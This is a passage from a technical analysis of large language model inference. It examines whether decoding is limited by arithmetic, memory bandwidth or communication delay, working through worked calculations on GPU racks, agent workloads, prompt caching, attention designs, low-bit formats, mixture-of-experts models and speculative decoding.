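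Epoch AI first gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per user, but uses 0.5 when it adds up the totals. The lower figure follows from its formula. Kimi has 61 layers and 64 attention heads, so attention over 8,500 tokens takes about 68 billion operations, or 0.19 microseconds at the rack's 8-bit speed of 360 PFLOP/s. The weights add 0.09 microseconds, which makes 0.28 milliseconds over 1,000 steps. Using 0.3 instead of 0.5 moves the crossover from 870 users to about 1,090, which doesn't affect the argument.

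The other, more important discrepancy is that Epoch AI describes long-context requests as "more deeply memory-bound", although its own crossover falls as prompts get longer. Its estimates for the world's stock of these chips also suggest that arithmetic is the limit. They drop by a factor of 40, from 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts to 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Cache reads per output token grow only about 15-fold between those lengths, so memory bandwidth alone cannot explain the drop, but the squared term in prefill can. The description would be right for a system that did not have to process the long prompt from scratch, but Epoch AI models every request as a single turn with a new prompt.

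### What the benchmark runs change

Epoch AI's fitted values come from Kimi K2.5, which has the same core architecture. They are 65% of peak arithmetic speed, 30% of peak bandwidth and a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. Applying them to the rack lowers its estimated throughput from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second, or 63% of the original estimate. This is very close to the 65% arithmetic efficiency, as expected if arithmetic is the limit.

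Dividing the arithmetic by 0.65 and the memory traffic by 0.3 moves the crossover from 870 users to about 4,500. Arithmetic then takes 2.3 milliseconds per user, and memory traffic takes 2,900 milliseconds plus 1.7 per user. With the lower figure for decode arithmetic, the crossover is at about 8,700 users. A provider could still run the rack that full, because each user would get about 65 tokens per second in the first case and 45 in the second, including the fixed delay, and Epoch AI sets the acceptable minimum at 35. So arithmetic remains the limit for this workload at full load, but by a small margin that depends on a rough estimate of bandwidth efficiency.

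That estimate is rough for several reasons. It uses the same three values for all the hardware. Before the fit, the model overestimated the speed of the 111 benchmark runs by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. The highest-throughput runs also used systems much smaller than a full rack.

The runs come from InferenceX, a public benchmark. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists three fixed-length tests, with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, 1,000 in and 8,000 out, and 8,000 in and 1,000 out. All three outputs are shorter than the reasoning chains for which the memory view is strongest.

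### The same rack with reasoning chains

Epoch AI's example has eight input tokens for every output token, but a reasoning model working on a hard mathematics problem generates more tokens than it receives. The following calculation keeps Epoch AI's rack and model but gives each user 1,000 tokens of input and 32,000 of output. On average, a decode step then attends to the whole prompt and half the output, or 17,000 tokens.

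| Work in an average decode step | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights, shared by all users | 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s | 868 µs |
| Reading one user's cache | 17,000 × 33 KB ÷ 576 TB/s | 1.0 µs |
| Weight arithmetic for one user | 64 billion ÷ 720 PFLOP/s | 0.09 µs |
| Attention arithmetic for one user | 136 billion ÷ 360 PFLOP/s | 0.38 µs |

Prefill hardly matters here, since a 1,000-token prompt spread over 32,000 steps adds about 0.003 microseconds to each. The time for a step is therefore

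step time = the larger of 868 µs + 1.0 µs × B and 0.47 µs × B

The first expression is larger for every B. Each additional user adds about twice as much time for memory traffic as for arithmetic, so arithmetic isn't the limit at any batch size, and the arithmetic units are busy at most about 47% of the time. Without much prefill, arithmetic could become the limit on this rack only if the texts averaged fewer than about 2,500 tokens.

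Epoch AI's fitted efficiencies widen the gap between memory time and arithmetic time, with each user adding 3.3 microseconds of memory traffic and 0.7 microseconds of arithmetic to each step. At the minimum speed of 35 tokens per second, a step lasts 28.6 milliseconds. The rack could then serve about 6,200 chains at once, and arithmetic would take 4.5 milliseconds of each step.

With chains of this length, the *NanoFlow* formulas also give the opposite result, with memory as the limit instead of arithmetic. Only about 90 requests fit on the eight A100s, so the arithmetic for a step takes about 5 milliseconds, while reading the memory still takes 40.

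A defender of the arithmetic view can answer that other customers' prompts can use the arithmetic that reasoning chains leave idle. On the figures above, a 32,000-token chain leaves about 17 milliseconds of the rack's arithmetic time unused, not counting the time for reading weights. An ordinary request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out needs 0.8 to 1 millisecond more arithmetic time than memory time, so it takes roughly 17 to 21 such requests to balance one long chain. A large public service may well have that mix, but a developer generating rollouts for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems does not, unless it runs customers' requests on the same machines.

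### Agents and reused prompts

Most of the prompt tokens that providers receive may now come from agents, which are models that work in a loop, running commands, reading files or searching and then deciding what to do next. Every call to the model includes the whole history of the task, so inputs get very long while each output stays short. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) compares recorded workloads and reports averages of 2.3 turns and 1,400 input tokens for a large set of chats, and 83 turns and 154,000 input tokens for a set of coding-agent sessions.

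*CacheWise* (2026) reports that coding agents would need about 21 times as much prefill per output token as chatbots if the server had to process each call from scratch. This seems at first to be strong support for the arithmetic view.

In practice, the server seldom has to process the whole prompt again. The new prompt begins with the same text as the previous one, and the keys and values for that text don't change when more text follows. If the server has kept the KV cache, it only has to process the new tokens. This is called prompt caching or prefix caching. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* gives the example of the twentieth call of a coding session, in which the server reads 234,900 tokens from the cache and prefills 1,600, and the model writes 390.

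Prompt caching removes prefill arithmetic but doesn't change decode. The model still has to read the cache for the entire history each time it writes a token, and the cache also takes up memory between calls.

### How much input comes from the cache

Several groups have recorded agents at work. The last column of this table divides the input that the server actually had to process by the output:

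| Workload | Input per output token | Input from cache | New input per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research agent at Microsoft | 52 | 80% | 10 |
| Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers | 294 | 95.7% | 13 |
| Agents running a software experiment | 437 | 97.1% | 13 |
| Claude Opus at one company | 758 | 99.3% | 5 |
| GLM on the same company's own servers | 178 | 86.4% | 24 |

The first row comes from *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 17 million calls from an agent that answers questions by searching company documents. The second comes from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues), which collected about 4,300 sessions from developers' daily work with two coding agents. The experiment in the third row comes from *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which reports the tokens used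 to produce the study itself. The last two rows come from *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), which compares a cloud model with one on a company's own hardware.

Total input per output token varies by a factor of 15, but new input per output token varies only by a factor of five. The new-input figures are close to the 8 and 25 input tokens per output token in Epoch AI's shorter examples. Agents therefore need roughly as much new prompt processing per output token as those examples assume, but they must read a far longer cache to write each token.

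*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger sample, 761 million GitHub Copilot calls from one week in June 2026. Median input was 68,000 tokens, median cached input was 63,000, and median output was 247. The ratio of median input to median output is about 275, but Copilot's logs omit reasoning tokens, so the true ratio is lower. The *TraceLab* counts include reasoning, and their median output is still only 214 tokens, because the agent stops so often to use a tool.

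Cache rates are high under more than one group's way of counting. *TokTier* (2026) found a cache rate of 94.1% for six other users of coding agents and cites 94.2% for a public set of agent runs.

Liu and colleagues found that about 90% of input came from the cache while an agent was working on a request, but only 55% when the user returned with another request. If the user had been away for less than two minutes, the median share was at least 95%. After ten minutes it was close to zero, presumably because the provider had deleted the cache to make room. Switching models reduced the average share to 8%, because one model cannot use another's keys and values.

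### Which limit agents reach

Epoch AI's rack model makes it possible to estimate what caching does to the balance. In *TraceLab*, the median call reuses about 119,000 tokens, adds 875 and writes 214. Treating these medians as a single call to Kimi K2.6 gives the following times per user, leaving out the weight reads that all users share:

| How the server handles the prompt | Arithmetic | Cache reads |
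|---|---|---|
| Processes all of it again | 51 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Reuses the cached part | 1.2–1.6 ms | 1.5 ms |

The higher arithmetic figure in the second row includes unpacking Kimi's compressed cache for the new tokens. Without reuse, arithmetic becomes the limit at about four users. With reuse, memory and arithmetic take about the same time at data-sheet speeds. If the rack reaches 65% of its arithmetic speed and 30% of its memory bandwidth, the cache reads take about 5 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 2 to 2.5 milliseconds, so memory is the limit.

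The average call is less favorable to the memory view, because a few calls miss the cache and have to process an entire history. In *TraceLab*, fewer than 10% of calls add at least 10,000 tokens, but those calls account for more than 70% of the new input. The average call has 154,000 input tokens, about 6,600 of them new, and 523 output tokens. At data-sheet speeds, it needs roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds of arithmetic and 4.6 milliseconds of cache reads. With the fitted efficiencies, it needs roughly 8 to 12 milliseconds of arithmetic and 15 milliseconds of cache reads. These estimates are crude because they multiply averages together, but they put agents near the balance point between arithmetic and memory.

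The way operators divide their hardware supports this view. Some large installations use separate GPUs for prefill and decode, so the split indicates how much hardware each phase needs. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on many kinds of chips in *AgentX*. In the tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, requests had a median input of 88,000 tokens and a median output of 413. One of the most competitive GB300 setups used 24 GPUs for prefill and 16 for decode, and a comparable GB200 setup used 16 and 12.

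Prefill therefore took more than half of the GPUs in a workload where most input can come from the cache. This is the best measured evidence for the arithmetic view in agent workloads, but it has two weaknesses. First, operators add prefill GPUs partly to shorten the wait for the first token when several new prompts arrive together. Second, DeepSeek V4 Pro limits part of its attention to a short window of recent tokens, which reduces memory traffic in decode.

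### Trading memory for arithmetic

How much arithmetic an agent needs depends on how long the provider can keep the agent's cache. In one *AgentX* test, a server of B300 GPUs had room for about 43 million tokens of cache in HBM. With 384 sessions running, 91% of the input was already cached there. A server of B200s, which have less HBM, had room for 22 million tokens. With 196 sessions running, 73% of the input was cached in HBM and nearly 20% more in the server's ordinary memory.

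Arya and colleagues estimate that storing the cache of every open session of the Microsoft research agent from its first call to its last would require up to 502 TB of HBM. The model would be running for only 5.6% of that time. Deleting caches after an hour without use would reduce the requirement to 141 TB and raise the share of calls that need full processing only from 4.1% to 4.5%.

Those totals assume the cache layout of Llama 2 70B, because Microsoft keeps its models' details confidential. That layout uses 328 KB per token, about ten times as much as Kimi K2.6's. With a cache like Kimi's, the 502 TB would shrink to about 50 TB, or the HBM capacity of four GB200 racks.

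A shortage of memory quickly leads to extra arithmetic. When Arya and colleagues replayed the agent's busiest hour with a tenth of the memory it needed, deleting the least recently used caches meant that 63% of calls had to process their whole context again. Keeping compressed 4-bit copies instead reduced this to 13.6%.

Cheaper, ordinary memory can also hold some of the cache. In a test that Quilici and colleagues describe, a server copied the cache for 32,000 tokens back from ordinary memory in about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. In another test, with DeepSeek V4, moving caches to ordinary memory when HBM was full raised output throughput by 82% compared with recomputing them.

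## The view that delay within each step sets the pace

At 50 tokens per second, a million-token chain takes about 5.6 hours. A provider with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many chains at once, but each one still takes 5.6 hours because every token depends on the one before it. To finish a chain sooner, the provider has to shorten each decode step or generate more than one token per step.

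Splitting the model among more chips shortens the step at first, since each chip reads a smaller share of the weights. But the chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and none can continue until they have. These exchanges take time even when the messages are tiny. According to the delay view, this waiting keeps a single chain slow.

### Why more chips stop helping

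Erdil extends his one-chip formula to several chips by adding a term for the exchanges:

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange + the larger of (weight bytes ÷ (chips × bandwidth)) and (2 × weights × batch size ÷ (chips × FLOP/s))

Adding chips shortens the second part and lengthens the first. A standard Transformer layer multiplies by four sets of weights, one after another, and each multiplication ends with an exchange between chips. If engineers split the weight matrices by both rows and columns, each exchange involves about √N of the N chips. Passing results around a ring of these chips at 1 microsecond per hop then takes about 2 × (√N − 1) microseconds.

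Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it needs 320 exchanges per token. Its weights take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each. On H100s with a bandwidth of 3.3 TB/s, and with a batch small enough that arithmetic is not the limit, the formula gives:

| H100s | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
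| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 102 |

Text generation is fastest with 26 GPUs, when exchanges between them already take more than 60% of each step. Adding more GPUs slows generation.

For large models, the shortest possible time per token is roughly

3 × (layers × exchanges per layer × time per hop)^(2/3) × (time to read the weights on one chip)^(1/3)

Bandwidth affects only the last factor, so its effect is weak. Doubling bandwidth would raise the peak speed for Llama 3 70B from 235 to about 310 tokens per second, while halving the time per hop would raise it to about 360. Erdil estimates more generally that doubling bandwidth cuts the time per token by around 20% or less when texts are short.

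The cube root fits the evidence he cites. Chips from Groq, a company that keeps weights in fast on-chip memory, have up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth, 24 times that of an H100. In 2024 they generated text only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips, and the cube root of 24 is 2.9.

The formula also implies that depth slows a model more than width, because every extra layer adds exchanges. If width grows with depth in the usual proportion, time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights. Google's PaLM models fit this well, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

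### What speed costs

In this simple version, the highest speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest setup. Erdil calls that result unrealistic because this version leaves out network bandwidth. Users share each read of the weights, but every user adds data to each exchange. With 100 sequences per GPU and vectors 10,000 numbers long, sending the data adds about 16 microseconds to an exchange. A provider that wants high speed therefore has to keep the batch small, which wastes memory bandwidth and arithmetic capacity.

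His full model adds this term and replaces the 1-microsecond hop with delays taken from Nvidia's communication software. An exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, plus 1.2 for each additional GPU within a server and 10 each time the number of servers doubles. Starting each weight multiplication takes another 4 microseconds. For Llama 3 70B, the fixed delays come to about 3.5 milliseconds per step. Without speculative decoding, these delays would limit generation to roughly 290 tokens per second even if reading the weights took no time.

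Running the full model over many batch sizes and numbers of GPUs produces a curve of cost against speed, which gets very steep at the fast end. For example, with speculative decoding, 54 H100s can serve DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, to 247 users at 116 tokens per second each, for $1.10 per million tokens. The fastest setup uses 14 H100s for a single user, who gets 215 tokens per second. At the same rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, those tokens cost about $36 per million, 33 times as much for less than double the speed.

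Customers seem willing to pay a lot for speed. Erdil assumes that a token's value grows with some power of the speed at which it arrives, and finds that a power of about three matches the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024. A token delivered twice as fast would then be worth eight times as much. He infers this from his own cost curves, so any errors in them also affect this estimate, but it would explain why some developers charge more for a "fast mode" in which the same model writes faster.

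At 100,000 tokens per user, Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, reads more cache than weights once it serves about seven users. Erdil agrees that memory bandwidth matters much more in such cases. Memory is therefore the main limit for a provider that wants to produce long chains cheaply. Exchanges still limit the top speed for a single user, so a customer who wants the fastest possible chain is limited mainly by delay.

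### How short the delay could be

Davies and colleagues, at Nvidia, ask what speeds future hardware could reach. Their model, LIMINAL, describes a chip by its arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and delay per exchange. Capacity determines how many chips a model needs and how many users fit. The other three determine the time per step, which is again the delay plus the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time.

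They assume much faster exchanges between chips than Erdil does, at 0.2 microseconds for small groups and 1.5 microseconds for groups of more than 16. As a result, adding chips keeps increasing speed up to much larger groups. Llama 3.1 405B reaches 86 tokens per second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. In Erdil's full model, it peaks at 122 tokens per second on 48 H100s, even with speculative decoding. The chips in the two studies have similar memory bandwidth, so most of the gap comes from the assumed delays.

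Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and LIMINAL counts three exchanges in each, or 378 per token. If 128 chips share the model at 1 byte per weight, and the time for caches and arithmetic is negligible, a single user gets roughly these speeds in tokens per second:

| Bandwidth per chip | 0.2 µs per exchange | 1.5 µs per exchange | 10 µs per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 TB/s | 1,150 | 740 | 220 |
| 30 TB/s | 5,500 | 1,500 | 260 |
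| 120 TB/s | 9,800 | 1,700 | 260 |

Increasing bandwidth thirtyfold raises speed by less than a fifth when each exchange takes 10 microseconds, but multiplies it by more than eight when each takes 0.2 microseconds. Davies and colleagues similarly find that doubling or quadrupling today's bandwidth helps a great deal if exchanges are fast, but that further increases help less and less. They also find that with ordinary HBM, 128 chips with slow exchanges are faster than 8 chips with very fast exchanges, so a long delay is no reason to keep a model on a few chips.

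With 128,000 tokens of text, the most advanced designs in the study reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second per user. The study concludes that hardware improvements alone cannot raise this to 10,000 tokens per second. At that speed, each step would last 100 microseconds, but the 378 exchanges in a step take 567 microseconds at 1.5 microseconds each. The remaining speedup would have to come from smaller models, shorter texts or ways of generating several tokens at once.

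Speculative decoding is already one such way. It checks several tokens together, so they share the exchanges as well as the weight reads. In Erdil's model, it raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost rises only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

LIMINAL also predicts that, for Llama 3 70B with short texts, giving up 7% of the top speed, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, raises throughput per watt nearly 30-fold. That is probably too optimistic, because LIMINAL assumes the same delay for an exchange however much data the users add to it.

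Measured systems are closer to Erdil's delays than to LIMINAL's. Epoch AI's fit to the Kimi K2.5 benchmark runs had a fixed overhead of 5 milliseconds per step. For a model with 61 layers, Erdil's fixed delays come to about 2.6 milliseconds and LIMINAL's to about 0.3. An overhead of 5 milliseconds limits a system to 200 steps per second, whatever its bandwidth. But the difference between Erdil's and LIMINAL's figures shows how much room engineers have to reduce that overhead.

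### Delay on a single chip

A model that fits on one GPU doesn't need to exchange data with other GPUs, but its decode steps can still take far longer than the memory reads. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, serving one user at a time with texts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. The work is aimed at robots and similar devices, where a single machine waits for the next token and there are no other requests to batch with its own.

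The faster a GPU's memory was, the smaller the share of its bandwidth the models used. With Qwen2.5-7B and the shortest text, the L4, a small GPU with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the H100, with 3,350 GB/s, reached only 27%. The H100 therefore generated text only about four times as fast as the L4, despite having 11 times the bandwidth.

Chen attributes this to the computer's main processor, which has to start each of the hundreds of small programs, or kernels, that the GPU runs in a decode step. Starting a kernel takes about the same time on any GPU, so the delay matters more when the GPU finishes its work quickly. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the whole sequence of kernels once and then replays the same kernels with a single command.

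Before the test, Chen set a speedup of 1.15 as the threshold. The explanation would fail if the H100 gained less than that or the L4 gained more. Over ten sessions, the H100's average step time fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.26. The L4's speedup was only 1.03.

The result supports the mechanism but leaves most of the gap unexplained. Reading the weights and cache should take the H100 about 4.6 milliseconds, so the original step was roughly 10 milliseconds too long, and CUDA Graphs removed 3 of those. Even afterwards, the H100 reached only 39% of its peak bandwidth. (The 27% figure comes from an earlier, slower run. The ten-session average corresponds to 31%.) Longer texts lowered the share of peak bandwidth reached on most of the GPUs, to 35% on the L4 for one model. A fixed delay would have raised it, because the delay takes up less of a longer step, so the test software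 was probably also reading the cache inefficiently.

There is good reason to doubt that these percentages apply to large services. Chen notes that serving programs such as vLLM already use CUDA Graphs. The benefit also shrank as the GPU got more work, to 1.11 with four sequences and 1.04 when those sequences were 16,384 tokens long. Large models spread over many GPUs also have launch delays, but they must exchange data between GPUs too, which Chen's setup could not measure.

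### The trade-off in deployed systems

Speed per user tends to fall as total throughput rises, so a single number is a poor measure of a system's performance. *MLPerf Endpoints*, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, plots total tokens per second against tokens per second per user as the number of simultaneous requests rises. MLCommons (2026) draws the results as steps instead of a smooth curve because performance can change abruptly between two measured points.

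In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) published results for Kimi K3, a successor to the Kimi models discussed above, on coding and office tasks with many turns. The figures for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest system, are provisional. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported a verified result for DeepSeek-R1 from an earlier round.

| System and model | Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each user |
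|---|---|---|---|
| 32 Vera Rubin GPUs, Kimi K3 | 1,024 | 41,414 | 50 |
| 48 GB300 GPUs, Kimi K3 | 48 | 2,210 | 56 |
| CoreWeave, DeepSeek-R1 | 16,384 | 441,740 | about 27 |

At CoreWeave's setting, a million-token chain would take more than ten hours, although the whole system generates a million tokens every 2.3 seconds.

The two Kimi K3 rows show how much throughput a system can lose near its maximum speed per user. To give each user at least 50 tokens per second, the GB300 system ran only one request per GPU, while the newer Vera Rubin system ran 32 and generated 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt. This ratio depends heavily on the minimum speed chosen, and NVIDIA gives a range of 5 to 10 across three models. It also reports that speed per user rose three- to fivefold at equal numbers of requests.

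That is a much larger jump than Erdil found between earlier generations, when speed at a given cost rose by about 25% each time. In his model, the top speed for Llama 3 70B rose only from 132 tokens per second on the A100 to 152 on the H100, although bandwidth rose by 64%. The newer result shows that per-user speed can still rise, but not which change mattered most, because Vera Rubin has faster memory, arithmetic and links, and the submission also used newer software.

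Smaller models can already run much faster. On gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, NVIDIA reported up to 1,000 tokens per second per user on B200 GPUs, and up to 60,000 tokens per second per GPU, though a GPU can't reach both speeds at once. At 1,000 tokens per second, generating a million tokens would take about 17 minutes.

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* puts the cost of serving the model on AMD's chip at $0.26 per million tokens, counting both input and output, when each user gets 50 tokens per second. Slower settings cost less.

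### When a faster chain is worth paying for

A user can often avoid the delay by running attempts in parallel. Sixty-four chains of 16,000 tokens contain about a million tokens, but if the provider can run them all at once at 50 tokens per second each, they finish in a little over five minutes. Parallel attempts work best when a program can check the answers or when the most common answer is usually right. They don't help if every attempt is too short to reach a solution, and how often that happens depends more on the model than on the hardware.

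Waiting is the other substitute for faster generation, and it is usually enough for single answers. Even a 128,000-token response, the longest that GPT-6.2 Astra allows, takes 43 minutes at 50 tokens per second. Someone with a hard research problem can wait that long, or overnight. A slow chain of reasoning reaches the same answer as a fast one, so delay affects when a capability is available and what it can be used for, but not whether the model has it.

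Delays add up when many long chains have to run one after another, most clearly in reinforcement learning. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout at R1-Zero's final limit of 65,536 tokens takes 22 minutes. If each round of training waited for such a rollout, a thousand rounds would take at least 15 days, however many chips were used. Developers can avoid part of the wait by starting new rollouts before the slowest ones finish, but the model then learns partly from rollouts generated by an older version of itself.

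Agents also work in sequence, since each action depends on the result of the last. Some of the benchmark's agent sessions run to 300 responses, by which point the median text is about 200,000 tokens long. Faster decode shortens only part of such a session, because the agent also waits for its tools and for the server to process new input. In the Vera Rubin run, one request in ten took more than 4.7 seconds to return its first token. At 50 tokens per second, a user would receive about 230 tokens in that time, slightly more than the median output of a coding-agent call in *TraceLab*.

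## The view that model and chip design keep moving the limit

The calculations so far show which resource runs out first for a given model and chip, but engineers can change both. If memory traffic slows decode, they can design models that read fewer bytes per token, check several tokens per read, or build chips with faster memory. Each change moves the limit, sometimes to a different resource, so on this view no single hardware trend determines the limit for long.

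### Storing less for each token

In the original Transformer, every attention head stores its own key and value for every token. The Llama models use grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values. This makes the cache of Llama 3 8B a quarter of the size it would be if every head stored its own.

DeepSeek's latent attention goes further by training the model to compress the information its heads use about each token into one vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 numbers for the token's position. Each head has a query, a list of numbers that it compares with the stored keys. The chip converts the query so that it can compare it directly with the compressed vectors. This gives mathematically the same result as unpacking the vectors into separate keys, which would take too long to do at every step.

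With 2 bytes per number, and 128 numbers in each separate key or value, the cache sizes per token are:

| Model | If every head stored its own | Actual design | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (grouped-query) | 524 KB | 131 KB | 4 times |
| Llama 2 70B (grouped-query) | 2,620 KB | 328 KB | 8 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 (latent) | 4,000 KB | 70 KB | 57 times |

Latent attention reads less memory but needs more arithmetic, because the compressed vector is longer than a single head's key. *The economics of speculative decoding* (2026) gives the formulas for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 64 heads. Comparing a new token with one earlier token takes about 139,000 operations, about four times the 33,000 needed for 64 ordinary heads, while the chip reads 28 times fewer bytes.

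### Reading only part of the text

Even with latent attention, every step reads an entry for every earlier token. Newer models avoid this in several ways. In sparse attention, a small index scores all the earlier tokens, and the model reads only the best matches in full. Sliding-window attention lets a layer see only the most recent tokens. Linear attention replaces the KV cache with a fixed-size block of numbers that summarizes the whole text so far, which it updates with each token.

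Models that use sliding windows or linear attention usually keep some ordinary attention layers so that they can still retrieve details from much earlier in the text. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these hybrids. Google's Gemma 4 31B has 10 ordinary layers out of 60, and the other 50 attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 12 ordinary layers out of 108 and uses a form of linear attention in the rest.

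If all of Gemma's layers store equally large entries, its cache at 32,000 tokens is about a fifth of the size it would be with 60 ordinary layers. The reduction can never exceed a factor of six, because the cache for the 10 ordinary layers keeps growing with the text.

DeepSeek V4 combines sparse attention with further compression by alternating two kinds of layers. The first kind merges every 128 tokens into a single entry and reads all the entries. The second merges every four tokens into an entry, scans an index of the entries and reads the best 512. At 128,000 tokens, a layer of plain latent attention would read about 74 MB per step at 1 byte per number. *The economics of speculative decoding* gives formulas by which the first kind reads about 0.6 MB and the second about 4.4 MB, with nearly all of the 4.4 MB going to the index. On average, the layers read 30 times less than plain latent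 attention, but the memory needed falls only about sixfold, because the second kind has to keep every entry in case a later token selects it.

These designs greatly reduce the squared term in *Kinetics* but don't remove it, because the ordinary layers and the index scans still read more data as the text gets longer.

### Using fewer bits

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take 5,600 GB at 16 bits each. A common 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights, so it averages 4.25 bits per weight and would reduce the total to about 1,490 GB.

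*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes an even smaller format on Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which stores each weight as a 3-bit number pointing to one of eight values in a small table. Each table serves 512 weights, so it adds only an eighth of a bit per weight. Kimi K3 would then take up about 1,090 GB and fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six, not counting its cache. After looking up the values, the chip multiplies them at 8-bit speed, half its 4-bit speed, so this format, too, saves memory but slows the arithmetic.

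The cache can shrink in the same way. Nvidia's software can store each value in 4 bits instead of 8, as Elmeleegy describes in *More Performance From Every Byte* (2026). That would reduce Kimi K2.6's cache from 33 KB per token to about 17 KB, plus scaling factors.

### What the savings cost in accuracy

There is less evidence about how these changes affect long chains of reasoning. Tschand and colleagues point out that models with the newer kinds of attention get state-of-the-art results in mathematics, coding and reasoning. These results show that the designs can work, but the models also differ from their rivals in size and training, so their scores don't isolate the effect of attention. *Kinetics* makes a cleaner comparison because it used the same models throughout. In its tests, block-sparse attention matched the accuracy of ordinary attention with far fewer resources.

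Koparkar (2026) writes in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that Nvidia's low-precision 4-bit number format does not sacrifice output quality. MLPerf Endpoints tests this kind of claim with a separate evaluation in which the model fixes real software bugs. SemiAnalysis checked OpenAI's new chip with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. These problems need only short answers, so the check could miss rounding errors that build up over tens of thousands of tokens.

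Nvidia's Rubin chips can set half of the attention scores to zero as they run, which doubles the speed of part of the calculation. Ibarra and colleagues note that Nvidia has published no accuracy data for this feature.

### Why experts save arithmetic but not memory

DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, so it needs about 33 times less arithmetic than a model that used them all. But the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. Quilici and colleagues report that Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a single server of B200s. Ma and Patterson point out that experts also increase communication between chips.

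The design also makes small batches less efficient. If a layer has E experts, each token uses k of them and the choices are random, a batch of B tokens needs on average

experts read = E × (1 − (1 − k ÷ E)^B)

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 256 experts per layer and uses six per token, plus one shared by every token. A batch of eight tokens uses about 44 different experts, almost as many as the 48 the chip would read if it processed the tokens separately. Once a batch has a few hundred tokens, the chip reads nearly all the experts, so further tokens add almost no reading. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 10,950 tokens on a B200 with 4-bit weights, compared with about 280 for a model without experts.

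### Checking several tokens per pass

In speculative decoding, the main model checks a run of guessed tokens, accepts those before the first one it rejects, and then adds a token of its own. This doesn't change the quality of the output, because guessed tokens are kept only if they pass the main model's check.

If each guess has the same chance a of being right and there are g guesses, the expected number of tokens per pass is

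tokens per pass = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

| Chance that a guess is right | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 7 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 |

The percentages are assumptions. In practice, later guesses are less reliable than earlier ones, so long runs of guesses gain less than the table shows.

For an older model without experts, checking extra tokens takes almost no extra time until arithmetic becomes the limit. In a model with experts, it requires more reading when batches are small. With a single user, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads seven experts per layer to process one token, including the shared one, and about 24 to check four. That is 3.5 times as much reading for 2.7 tokens, if 75% of the guesses are right, so speculation increases the memory traffic per token in the expert layers by about a quarter. This probably overstates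 the increase somewhat, since neighboring tokens may use similar experts. Speculation still saves reads of the other weights and exchanges between chips. With several hundred users, the chip already reads nearly every expert, so checking extra tokens adds almost no reading.

Latent attention weakens the gain for a different reason: it is already near the balance point with one new token per sequence. On a B200 with 16-bit attention arithmetic, a second token makes arithmetic the limit. Tschand and colleagues use 8-bit arithmetic on Rubin, where the balance point is 758 operations per byte and reaching it would take about four tokens.

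### Speculation in the 32,000-token example

Speculation can change the result for the rack of 72 GB200s that serves Kimi K2.6 with 1,000 tokens of input and 32,000 of output. Without it, memory was the limit at every batch size. With three guesses, the main model checks four tokens per pass, which quadruples the arithmetic and leaves the reads unchanged:

| Work in an average step | 1 token per pass | 4 tokens per pass |
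|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights, shared by all users | 868 µs | 868 µs |
| Reading one user's cache | 1.0 µs | 1.0 µs |
| Weight arithmetic for one user | 0.09 µs | 0.36 µs |
| Attention arithmetic for one user | 0.38 µs | 1.5 µs |

For B users, the step time is now

step time = the larger of 868 µs + 1.0 µs × B and 1.9 µs × B

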